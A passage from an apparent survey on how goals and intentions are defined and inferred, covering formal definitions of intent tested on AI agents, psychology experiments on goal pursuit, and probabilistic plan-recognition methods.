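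Another example is a student much like Ann. Studying lowers her utility by 1 but brings good grades, which add 10 and lead to a job, which adds another 10. If the grades were assured, the job would follow and she wouldn't need to study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades. The subgoal rule gives that answer without the extra variable, because it starts from the job and works back to the grades.

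*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its basic version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he could get the money without it, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

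Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier definition. Consider a video app that recommends addictive content to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching and is the best outcome for the system, although the system can't make anyone fall asleep. Because the earlier definition treats the best possible result as the intended one, it implies that the system intends people to "watch" by falling asleep and doesn't intend the watching that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues instead consider outcomes in particular circumstances, and they prove that under their definition agents intend only what they believe they can influence.

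Their definition deliberately covers only what lawyers call direct intent. The law may also recognise indirect intent, for instance when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money and is almost certain to kill the people on board. A system that judges responsibility may need both, but direct intent is more useful for predicting what someone will do next.

### Tests on AI agents

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based only on whether the agent changes its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

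They applied the behavioural test to results from CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

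Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

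Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Any test that works by changing a language model's prompt has this problem, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model other information.

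These were demonstrations on single exchanges, with no figures for how often each response occurred. Ward and colleagues also couldn't check every combination of outcomes that might have motivated an agent, which the full definition requires.

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes two measures for judging responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. *Agency* measures how far the system's choices could have changed the probability of the outcome. The *intention quotient* measures where its behaviour fell between making the outcome as unlikely as possible and making it as likely as possible. A low quotient is good evidence that a car wasn't trying to hit a pedestrian, but a high one is weaker evidence of intention because side effects can also score highly. If a filling is the only thing that would hurt the dentist's patient, taking the surest route to a filling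 also makes pain as likely as possible, so the quotient is 1 for both the intended filling and the unintended pain.

### How people judge side effects

In 1997, Joshua Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle studied the everyday notion of intentional action. They asked students to rate how intentional 20 behaviours were, and the students largely agreed with one another, whether or not they had been given a definition of "intentional". When other people wrote their own definitions, they mostly mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to act, and awareness of acting. A further experiment showed that skill also mattered. People seldom said that someone who wanted a tossed coin to land tails up had intentionally made it do so, unless they learned that he had trained himself to control the toss.

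In Malle and Knobe's model, an intention requires a desire and a belief, and an intentional action also requires awareness and skill. The dentist's patient does not desire pain, so he neither intends it nor brings it about intentionally.

Knobe's next finding didn't fit this model. In a study published in 2003, he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and the programme goes ahead with both results. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, 77% said he had intentionally sent them into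 the line of fire, while 30% of those who read the other version said he had intentionally sent them out of it.

This difference, now known as the Knobe effect, is one of the more reliable results in experimental philosophy. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the chairman study with nearly 8,000 people. On a seven-point scale of how intentional each outcome was, they rated the harm at about 5.3 and the help at about 2.2. Other researchers have found the effect in four- and five-year-olds.

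Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. Others think people know the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but say he did because denying it would seem to excuse him. A related view is that the wish to blame him distorts their judgement.

Two later experiments count against explanations based only on blame. In Knobe's, an executive in Nazi Germany knows that a profitable change will, as a side effect, violate a racial identification law. Of the people asked, 81% said he violated the law intentionally, though few would blame him for it. When the change fulfilled the law's requirements instead, only 30% said he fulfilled them intentionally. In Edouard Machery's, a man buys a smoothie although he has to pay an extra dollar for it, and 95% said he paid the extra dollar intentionally.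 When the smoothie came with a free commemorative cup, 45% said he got the cup intentionally. Machery concludes that people consider a cost intentional when someone accepts it for a benefit. But this doesn't easily explain the chairman, who doesn't regard the harm as a cost. Knobe's broader idea, that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they would normally expect, seems to fit more of the cases.

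People were asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, which matters for a theory of goals because they are less willing to say that harming the environment was his *intention*. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Bratman allows it in some cases, while Alfred Mele's 2001 analysis rules it out. A program that interprets people's speech therefore needs separate rules for "intentionally" and "goal". If it treated every harm that people call intentional as one of the agent's goals, it would predict that the chairman would keep polluting after the programme stopped making money.

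## How psychologists explain goal pursuit, compared with the axioms

The chairman experiments concern how people talk about intentions. Other psychologists study which goals people take up, how hard they work for them and when they give up. Hobbs and Gordon don't try to explain any of this, but a program that uses their axioms to infer goals will make mistakes if people behave very differently from what its rules predict.

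### Expectancy and value

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, set out what Wigfield, Tonks and Klauda (2009) describe as the first formal expectancy-value model of achievement:

```
motivation  =  motive × expectancy × incentive
```

The motive is a lasting disposition to seek some kind of satisfaction, such as pride in an accomplishment. The expectancy is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, and the incentive is how attractive success would be. Oklahoma State University's *Expectancy-Value Theory* explains that the terms are multiplied because a person needs both some hope of success and some interest in it.

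Atkinson assumed that people take more pride in succeeding at harder tasks, so if P is the chance of success, its incentive is 1 − P. Failing at an easy task is more embarrassing, so the incentive of failure is −P. People also differ in how strongly they want to avoid failure. With Ms for the motive to succeed and Mf for the motive to avoid failure, the two sides combine as follows:

```
net motivation  =  Ms × P × (1 − P)  −  Mf × (1 − P) × P
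                =  (Ms − Mf) × P × (1 − P)
```

Suppose Ann can choose among three logic courses:

| Course | Chance of passing | Net motivation if Ms = 2, Mf = 1 | Net motivation if Ms = 1, Mf = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Advanced | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

A student who cares more about succeeding than about avoiding failure picks the intermediate course. A student who is more afraid of failing would rather take none of the courses, but if she must take one, she picks either the one she is very unlikely to fail or the one nobody would blame her for failing.

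Atkinson tested a related prediction, that people who have no choice of task work hardest when the odds are about even. He offered female students a small cash prize and varied the stated number of competitors and prizes. They did better at middling odds than at extreme ones, whether they scored high or low on a measure of the achievement motive. In some later data, people preferred a chance of success nearer to 0.3 or 0.4 than to 0.5, so the evidence for a peak at middling odds is stronger than the evidence that the peak is at exactly even odds.

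The Hobbs-Gordon axioms have no equivalent of this formula. The subgoal rule depends on whether Ann believes that studying causes passing, but not on how likely she thinks it is, and the definition of trying doesn't include degrees of effort. The gap matters most for the fearful student, because an observer who sees her sign up for the advanced course would infer that she wants to master difficult logic, when she may only want to have an excuse ready.

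Atkinson's theory also shows that the word "fail" is ambiguous. He argues that a fearful person who can't leave will work hard, because doing nothing would guarantee failure. Under Hobbs and Gordon's definition, only people who try can fail, so doing nothing would prevent failure. English allows both uses. A student who never opens a book fails the exam, although she didn't fail at anything she was trying to do. A program that reads "Ann failed logic" therefore shouldn't conclude that she tried.

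### Explaining success and failure

According to Bernard Weiner's 1985 attribution theory, which Hobbs and Gordon summarise in their survey of the psychology of goals, people attribute success or failure to ability, effort, task difficulty, or luck. These causes differ in whether they are internal to the person, stable, and controllable. Ability, for example, is internal and fairly stable, while luck is external and changes from one occasion to the next.

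How people explain a failure affects what they do next. If Ann thinks she failed because she has no talent for logic, she will expect to fail again and may give up. If she blames a lack of effort, she has a reason to try the resit. Carol Dweck tested this in 1975 with 12 children who gave up easily after failing at arithmetic. She taught half of them to blame their failures on too little effort, and gave the others only problems they could solve. Afterwards, the first group coped much better with failure. The study was very small, but it changed the children's explanations instead of only recording them.

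Weiner's four causes fit easily into a causal complex. Ann's talent, her studying, an easy paper and a lucky choice of chapters may all belong to the complex that produced her pass, and a person making an attribution picks one of them as *the* cause. Hobbs and Gordon say someone has lucked out when the attempt didn't cause the result, as with the professor who gave everyone an A, but in Weiner's theory luck can also explain a result that the attempt helped to cause. If Ann studied three chapters out of ten and the exam happened to cover those three, she succeeded under the axiom, but she might well say she was lucky.

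The axiom for failure contains no reason for the failure, so a program can't use it to predict whether Ann will try again. A defeasible rule could add that people who blame a stable cause tend to drop the goal. Such a rule would suit the Hobbs-Gordon project well, because the explanations people give, which Weiner studies, are part of everyday psychology.

### Feedback and hard goals

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier describe goal pursuit as a feedback loop, like a thermostat's. A person compares the present situation with the goal, acts to reduce the difference, and compares again. The loops form a hierarchy in which each one sets the target for the one below. For example, the goal of being a good student sets the target of passing logic, which sets the target of finishing a chapter tonight. In one of their experiments, people copied drawings with or without a mirror in front of them.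 A mirror tends to make people think about themselves, and those who had one looked back at the original more often, as if comparing their work with a standard.

The hierarchy resembles a chain of subgoals, and the comparing resembles the plan monitoring that Hobbs and Gordon describe. But Carver and Scheier add a second loop, which monitors the speed of progress. Slow progress feels bad and makes people push harder, or give up if they lose hope, while fast progress feels good and lets them ease off. In 2010, Daniel Fulford, Carver and others asked people to report on their goals several times a day for three weeks, and found that effort tended to drop after unexpectedly good progress. So if Ann gets ahead of her revision timetable and takes Wednesday off, she may want to pass as much as ever, and a program that always attributes less studying to a weaker desire to pass would misinterpret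 her day off.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory deals with the content of the goal. Their main finding is that people perform better with a specific, hard goal than when told to do their best. In a 1975 field study, logging trucks were loaded to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After the company gave the drivers a goal of 94%, the loads rose to around 90%. In a 2002 review, Locke and Latham reported average advantages of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations for specific, hard goals over "do your best". (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average.) The effect depends on people being committed to the goal and able to reach it.

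These results seem to contradict Atkinson, who predicted less effort when success is unlikely, but the theories are partly about different things. Atkinson varied the odds of winning a prize, whereas Locke and Latham varied the standard that people accepted for their own work. Someone who aims for 90% and gets 80% misses the goal but still does better than someone who aims for 60% and reaches it.

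Hobbs and Gordon's eventuality types can represent specificity, since "score at least 80%" has fewer possible instances than "do well". The definition of failure then helps to explain Locke and Latham's finding. Almost any mark can count as an instance of Ann doing her best, so she never has to admit that she failed. The axioms don't imply that she will therefore work less.

### One means for several goals

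Arie Kruglanski and colleagues' 2002 goal systems theory treats goals and means as a network. Several means can serve one goal (equifinality), and one means can serve several goals (multifinality). Hobbs and Gordon's theory allows for both. Equifinality is one reason the subgoal rule has an etcetera literal, and multifinality is why the importance axioms need upper bound supergoals.

Kruglanski's theory goes further in explaining how people choose. Other things being equal, a means that serves two goals is more attractive than a means that serves one. If Ann could study equally well at home, her wish to pass doesn't explain why she goes to the library, but her friends studying there does. This gives some content to the etcetera literal, which otherwise leaves the choice of means unexplained.

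In experiments that Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski published in 2007, people judged a means less effective for one goal when they learned that it also served another. Under the subgoal rule, Ann's belief that studying in the library helps her pass does not depend on her friends. If the experiments are right, thinking about her friends may weaken that belief.

Abduction has trouble with acts that have several purposes. Gordon's method penalises extra assumptions, so once the wish to pass has explained the library visit, adding the wish for company makes the explanation worse. The program would therefore report only one of Ann's two reasons. The remedy is a more detailed observation, that she went to the library *rather than staying at home*, which the wish to pass can't explain alone. Judging the strength of each reason is harder still. Atkinson calls behaviour with several motives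 "overdetermined", and warns that a person's effort clearly indicates the strength of one motive only when no other motive is at work.

### What thriving might contain

Hobbs and Gordon leave each person and culture to define thriving, and psychologists who classify goals have collected evidence about what people would include. In 2001, Ada Chulef, Stephen Read and David Walsh gathered 135 goals from earlier research, including Henry Murray's list of 44 personality variables and Milton Rokeach's 36 values. They asked adults in three age groups to sort the goals into piles of similar ones, then used a statistical procedure to turn the piles into a hierarchy. The broadest division was between goals involving other people and goals for oneself, and the social goals divided again into those involving family and those involving everyone else. The three age groups produced similar results.

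Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with 161 motives. This time there were three broad groups, which they named meaning, communion and agency. Below these were nine clusters:

- morality and virtue
- religion and spirituality
- self-actualization
- avoidance
- social relating
- family
- health
- mastery and competence
- financial and occupational success

The list is a useful starting point for a program that needs candidate goals, and it supports Hobbs and Gordon's decision not to equate thriving with survival or pleasure. But the hierarchy reflects how people sorted goals by similarity, not whether one goal helps to bring about another. Passing an exam and getting promoted might both belong under success at work, yet Ann may want to pass for the sake of her family, which is in a different cluster. A program that treated the hierarchy as subgoal relations would get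 her reasons wrong. Sorting also doesn't show how common or important a goal is, so the program would have to get its prior probabilities from somewhere else.

The change from two broad groups to three is another reason for caution. The broad groups depend on both the goals listed and the method of grouping them, so neither study establishes that thriving has a particular number of parts.

### Wanting without doing

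Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. Much of the research concerns exercise. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Differences in intention therefore account for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the differences in behaviour. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that older meta-analyses of physical activity found 23% to 28%.

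A habit of exercising could produce both the intention to exercise and the exercise itself, so a correlation between them doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* avoids this problem by pooling 47 experiments in which researchers randomly chose whose intentions to strengthen. Raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations raised the behaviour by 0.36, so intentions do cause behaviour, but the behaviour changed only just over half as much as the intentions did.

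Another way to measure the gap is to count the people who intend to do something and don't. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a meta-analysis in which 47.6% of people who intended to be physically active were not. Of everyone in the studies, 38.7% intended to be active and were, while 33.0% intended to be and weren't. Fewer than 5% were active without intending to be, which leaves roughly a quarter who neither intended to be active nor were.

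At least 88% of the people who exercised had intended to (38.7 out of at most 43.7), but so had more than half of those who didn't exercise (33.0 out of at most 61.3). An observer who sees someone exercise therefore has good evidence that the person wanted to, but can't conclude much about what someone wanted when they don't exercise. Similarly, the student who walks past the library every evening in exam week may still care a great deal about the exam.

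Hobbs and Gordon's published axioms don't include a rule that wanting causes doing. The subgoal rule ends with wanting the means, and the definition of trying applies only when the wanting does lead to action. But a program that explains actions needs such a rule, and Gordon's program for the triangle questions has several. In general form it would be:

```
a has doing e as a goal ∧ etc  →  a does e
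```

The exercise data suggest giving this rule's etcetera literal a probability of about 0.52 for regular exercise. The probability would presumably be higher for easier actions, such as answering the phone.

Jekauc and colleagues give a reason not to apply such a figure to one person. It could mean that everyone follows through about half the time, or that half of all people always do and the other half never do. An assistant can't tell which from group data, but it could after watching Ann for a month. Intentions also change quickly. In one study they cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to exercise was within individuals from day to day, rather than between individuals. A rule about goals therefore needs to include the time, since what Ann wanted on Monday may not be what she wants on Thursday.

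Part of the gap between intention and behavior comes from poor measurement. Researchers often ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. In the axioms' terms, they ask about a broad eventuality type and then check for instances of a narrower one. Jekauc and colleagues recommend asking every day about a specific event, such as Friday's fitness class, and then recording whether the person attends.

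Some of the conditions hidden in the etcetera literal are known. A 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, *From Intention to Enactment*, found that more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly didn't report doing so later. Those who did report it had stronger intentions, stronger habits and more definite plans for when and how to act. Plans for dealing with obstacles made no further difference. A programmer could take the first three out of the literal and make them explicit conditions.

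Habits can also mislead an observer. If Ann has revised after dinner for months, she may open her notes the evening after the exam before remembering that it is over. An observer would be wrong to infer a current goal from that action, and under Hobbs and Gordon's definition she isn't trying to pass.

### If-then plans

One of the best-studied ways to narrow the gap is an *implementation intention*, or if-then plan, which links a situation to an action. For example, someone with the goal "I want to prepare for the exam" might form the plan "If I finish dinner on a weekday, then I will answer three practice questions." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that such plans make people notice the situation more quickly and start the action almost automatically.

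Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests and found average benefits from planning of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had a strict if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted the goal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall average as 0.36 and the average for behaviour as 0.27. With an effect of 0.27, a typical person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. The strictest correction for unpublished negative results cut the overall average to 0.15. Estimates have shrunk since 2006, when a smaller meta-analysis put the effect at 0.65.

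Newer and narrower reviews also find small effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only trials with true if-then plans and a comparison group that was also encouraged to eat better. Planners reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, but these reports were not verified. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies, which fell to 0.18 without outliers.

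The effect of planning varies widely between trials. In a study of 114 women, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, compared with 69% of the rest. In a trial with 287,228 American voters, turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to be phoned and asked to plan their trip to the polls, and 42.9% among those assigned no call. Many of the voters never answered the phone, which diluted the effect, and the women in the screening study were already keen to go.

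The axioms don't easily explain why if-then plans work. Ann already wants to pass and believes that practice questions help, so answering them is already a subgoal. A plan adds no new goal and no new belief about what causes passing. It changes only how reliably the subgoal leads to action, which the etcetera literal represents in the rule from wanting to doing. A program could make that literal more probable for people who have a plan, but current evidence supports only a slight increase.

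Automatic actions of this kind still count as trying under Hobbs and Gordon's definition. When Ann opens her notes after dinner without thinking about it, her subgoal caused the plan and the plan caused the action. In their theory, causation normally carries over from step to step, so the subgoal normally counts as a cause of the action.

### Goals people don't know they have

Hobbs and Gordon state that an agent can have a goal without knowing it. Their rule about self-knowledge allows this because believing that one has a goal implies having it, but the rule does not include the converse. This fits how people ordinarily talk about goals. For example, Ann's friends might say that she took the course to impress her brother, and that she would be the last to admit it.

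For a time, experiments on *goal priming* seemed to strongly support this idea. In a typical experiment, people do a word puzzle containing words such as "achieve" and then work harder on another task, apparently without connecting the two. *From Primed Concepts to Action*, a meta-analysis of 133 studies, found an average effect of about 0.35. A later meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2023), also found a moderate effect and concluded that people's goals partly control how they respond to words about behaviour.

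However, independent teams that closely repeated individual priming experiments have mostly failed to get the original results. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) rightly argues that pooling the original studies can't answer these failures, because the average has the same faults as the studies. Suppose priming does nothing, 100 laboratories test it, and only the five with the most impressive chance results publish. The average of the published studies will show a clear effect, however many people took part in each.

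The dispute extends to the workplace. *An updated meta analysis of the primed goal* (2023) replies to David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo, who had found signs of publication bias in the field experiments. It reports an effect of 0.67 from 11 of them, with 534 participants. The experiments averaged fewer than 50 people each, and the reported effect is more than twice the average effect of if-then plans on behaviour. So large an effect would be surprising, since employees barely notice the picture used as a prime but make plans deliberately.

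So a program shouldn't assume that a library poster about success gave Ann the goal of succeeding. But the failure of priming experiments doesn't show that people know all their goals, because priming is only a claim about where some goals come from. Ann's friends based their suspicion on other evidence, perhaps that she mentions the course only when her brother is in the room. A program can use abduction to reach the same conclusion from that evidence, provided that it doesn't require Ann to agree.

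### When the everyday theory can be wrong

A theory of everyday thinking can be wrong about how the mind works and still lead to correct inferences about goals. A mistake in the theory matters for this purpose only if it changes which goal looks most likely. For example, it makes little difference whether Ann's mind runs feedback loops or monitors a plan, as long as both accounts connect the same actions with the same goals.

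The intention-behaviour gap can change that. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that Ann wants to study in the library on weekday evenings, and on Tuesday she doesn't go. Suppose also that a student without this goal would stay away 95% of the time. If the program's rule implies that people who want to go do so 95% of the time, its confidence falls to 17%:

```
0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95)  =  0.17
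```

If people who want to go manage it only half the time, the same calculation gives 68%:

```
0.8 × 0.50 / (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95)  =  0.68
```

The assistant might clear the study sessions from her calendar under the first rule, but under the second it would leave them in and perhaps offer a reminder.

The first rule isn't really a fault of everyday psychology, since anyone who has broken a New Year's resolution knows that wanting something isn't enough. The probabilities of the etcetera literals can reflect this knowledge, and psychological experiments are a better source for them than a programmer's intuition. A program that copies everyday reasoning is more likely to be wrong where people lack the relevant knowledge. For example, few observers would guess that a student chose the hardest course because she was afraid of failing, so a program that reproduced their reasoning perfectly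 would make the same mistake.

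## Inferring goals by probability and planning

To interpret Ann's missed evening in the library, the assistant needed figures for how often students who want to study there stay away, and how often other students do. In etcetera abduction, someone has to supply figures like these for every rule. Inverse planning uses a planning program to calculate many of them, assuming that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently.

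### Inverse planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out inverse planning in 2009 as a model of how people understand each other's actions. An observer lists the goals a person might have and gives each one a prior probability. For each goal, a planner works out how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the person did. The observer applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each prior by this likelihood and dividing by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

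The usual formula for the likelihood of a single action is:

```
P(action | goal)  =  exp(−β × cost(action, goal))
                     ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost(a, goal))
                       over every available action a

P(goal | actions)  ∝  P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × ...
```

Here `cost(action, goal)` is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that starts with the action and reaches the goal, and `exp(x)` is e to the power x. The parameter β measures how reliably the person acts well. If β is 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal. As β increases, the person chooses the lowest-cost plan more often. When β is above 0, mistakes that add more cost are rarer, so Ann might take a slightly longer path to the library but would seldom walk in the opposite direction.

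*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of calculation with the judgments of 120 people. They watched a human and a robot move through a maze to collect one of four coloured gems, and marked the gems they thought the team might be after. Some also saw an instruction from the human, such as a request for the blue key. For the calculation, the language model GPT-3 estimated how likely each instruction was under a given plan. The calculated probabilities correlated at 0.96 with people's judgments, and instructions led to faster and more confident inferences than actions alone. The formula therefore predicts people's conclusions, though they may reach them in some other way.

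The formula above assumes that the person knows the facts. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calculates costs from the situation the agent *believes* it is in, and infers beliefs and goals together. Suppose Ann walks toward the library on a day when it is closed. A program that assumes she knows this has to conclude that she is going somewhere else, while one that also infers her beliefs can conclude that she wants to study and doesn't know the library is closed.

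### Comparing two plans for each goal

An observer often sees only some of a person's actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, deal with this by running an ordinary planner twice for each goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the second finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference:

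```
Δ  =  cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations
      − cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't

P(observations | goal)  =  1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))
```

An unmodified planner can do this if each observed action has a marker. The action switches its marker on only if the previous observed action's marker is already on. The last marker is therefore on exactly when a plan contains all the observations in order, so "last marker on" or "last marker off" can be added to the goal.

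Suppose Ann walks past the fountain, and she might be going to the library or the café. With β = 1:

| Goal | Cheapest plan past the fountain | Cheapest plan avoiding it | Δ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 steps | 12 steps | −2 | 0.88 |
| Café | 9 steps | 8 steps | +1 | 0.27 |

If the two goals are equally probable beforehand, the probability that she is going to the library is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The answer depends heavily on β. With β = 5 it is above 0.99, and with β = 0.1 it is only 0.54, because someone who wanders that much is nearly as likely to pass the fountain on the way to one goal as the other.

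Ramírez and Geffner show that comparing the fitting plan with the best plan overall would lose information. Suppose someone can move only up, down, left or right on a grid, and the first move is up. One possible goal is straight ahead and two others are ahead but off to the sides. Moving up is part of a shortest route to each goal, so this comparison would not distinguish them. But someone heading straight up would need a detour to avoid that move, while someone heading for a side goal could have started sideways and taken an equally short route. The first move is therefore better evidence for the goal straight ahead.

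An earlier version of their method accepted a goal only if the observed actions were part of a perfectly efficient plan for reaching it. In one example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals by a route that isn't efficient for any of them, so the earlier version would reject all six. The newer version ranks the goals and identifies the right one by the eleventh step.

They tested it on six kinds of problem, including recognising which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks, which servers a hacker was attacking, and which meal someone was preparing. With an optimal planner and half of the person's actions, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones. With only a tenth of the actions, it was among them in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of problem. This result is weaker for the block words, because six goals on average tied for first place. The optimal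 planner took 20 minutes or more on those problems. A faster planner took under a minute but often missed the right word when it had few observations.

The method also takes a shortcut, similar to etcetera abduction's scoring of single explanations, by considering only one optimal plan of each kind. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the method gives a likelihood of 0.5, although 0.25 would be more accurate.

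### Infants and unfinished acts

These methods recognise inefficient behaviour, but people can also identify goals that nobody reaches. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-olds can do this. Meltzoff made five objects that the children couldn't have seen before, such as a small dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Some children watched an adult pull it apart. Others saw the adult try three times, with a hand slipping off the end each time. The adult said nothing about failing and kept a neutral face. Each child then had 20 seconds with the object.

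The children who had seen only failures completed the acts about as often as those who had seen successes. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same slipping movements, and the children who watched it were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

*Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) suggests that the children may have learned about the objects instead. When a string of beads touches the rim of a cup and falls outside, a child may notice that beads fit into cups without thinking about what the adult wanted. In one condition, a screen hid the adult's actions, so infants saw the objects only before and after. In another, infants saw the relevant parts touching but no attempt. Over the 20 seconds, both groups completed the acts as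 often as infants who had watched failed attempts.

This weakens the evidence that infants infer goals, because it shows that they can produce the same behaviour without inferring goals. It doesn't fully explain the result with the machine, which moved the dumbbell in much the same way as the adult did. The machine may have distracted the children, though. But adults easily see what the experimenter was trying to do, and a program that infers goals should too.

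### Planners who don't think far enough ahead

Some failures come from poor planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants the blue gem picks up the nearest key and uses it on the first door in the way. It can then never reach the gem, because it should have collected two other keys first.

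Ramírez and Geffner's method rules out the blue gem here, even though that goal best explains what the agent did. No plan that includes the wasted key leads to the gem, so the cost of fitting the observations is infinite and their likelihood under that goal is zero.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume instead that agents plan only a little at a time. The agent searches through a limited, randomly chosen number of possible states, heads for the most promising one, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. Such an agent can easily waste a key because it hasn't looked far enough ahead to see the problem this will cause. The observer keeps hypotheses that each consist of a goal and a partial plan. It drops those that predict the agent's moves badly, and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation.

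They compared this method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which first works out how good every action would be in every state for each goal, then treats mistakes as random. They also gave that method an artificial advantage by telling it in advance which paths the agents would take. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method's top choice was right after three quarters of the agent's path:

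| Problem | Number of goals | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Earlier method | Earlier method, told the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block words | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Computer attacks | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

On two of the problems, the earlier method did no better than guessing because it couldn't finish its calculations. It did well when given the paths in advance, which suggests that most of the new method's advantage in accuracy comes from needing less computation. In the maze, the new method averaged under a second per step, while the earlier one averaged more than two and a half minutes.

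Human judgments provide better evidence for the new account of mistakes. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agents' goals on ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's probabilities and at only 0.51 with the earlier method's, even when the earlier method was given the paths. In one case, an agent took a key, then turned back for a second key that was needed only for the blue gem. People changed their guess to the blue gem, and the new method's probabilities shifted the same way. The earlier method still gave the yellow gem a higher probability because it treats turning back as a random error.

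Most of the inefficient paths in the accuracy tests came from the same planning model that the observer assumed, which makes the goals easier to infer. But the method also worked fairly well on paths from five people, identifying the goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the block words.

### Getting the goal from the difference between success and failure

Hobbs and Gordon define failure in terms of a goal. In *Location-Based Reasoning about Complex Multi-Agent Behavior*, Sadilek and Kautz (2012) do the reverse, extracting a goal from examples of success and failure.

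The data come from four games of capture the flag, with seven players a side, on a university campus. A player tagged on the opponents' territory is captured and has to stay where he is until a teammate frees him. Each player carried a GPS device. The readings were typically off by three metres, so the program couldn't determine from them whether one player had touched another. It had to infer this from later events, such as a player standing still for several minutes while nearby opponents ignored him.

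Sadilek and Kautz wrote their rules in Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each first-order rule, so that breaking a rule makes a situation less probable without making it impossible. Some rules are strict and allow no exceptions. They began with rules for successful captures, and the program then did the following:

1. It copied each rule about captures, replacing "capture" with "failed capture".
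2. It compared the strict rules with examples that people had labelled as failed captures.
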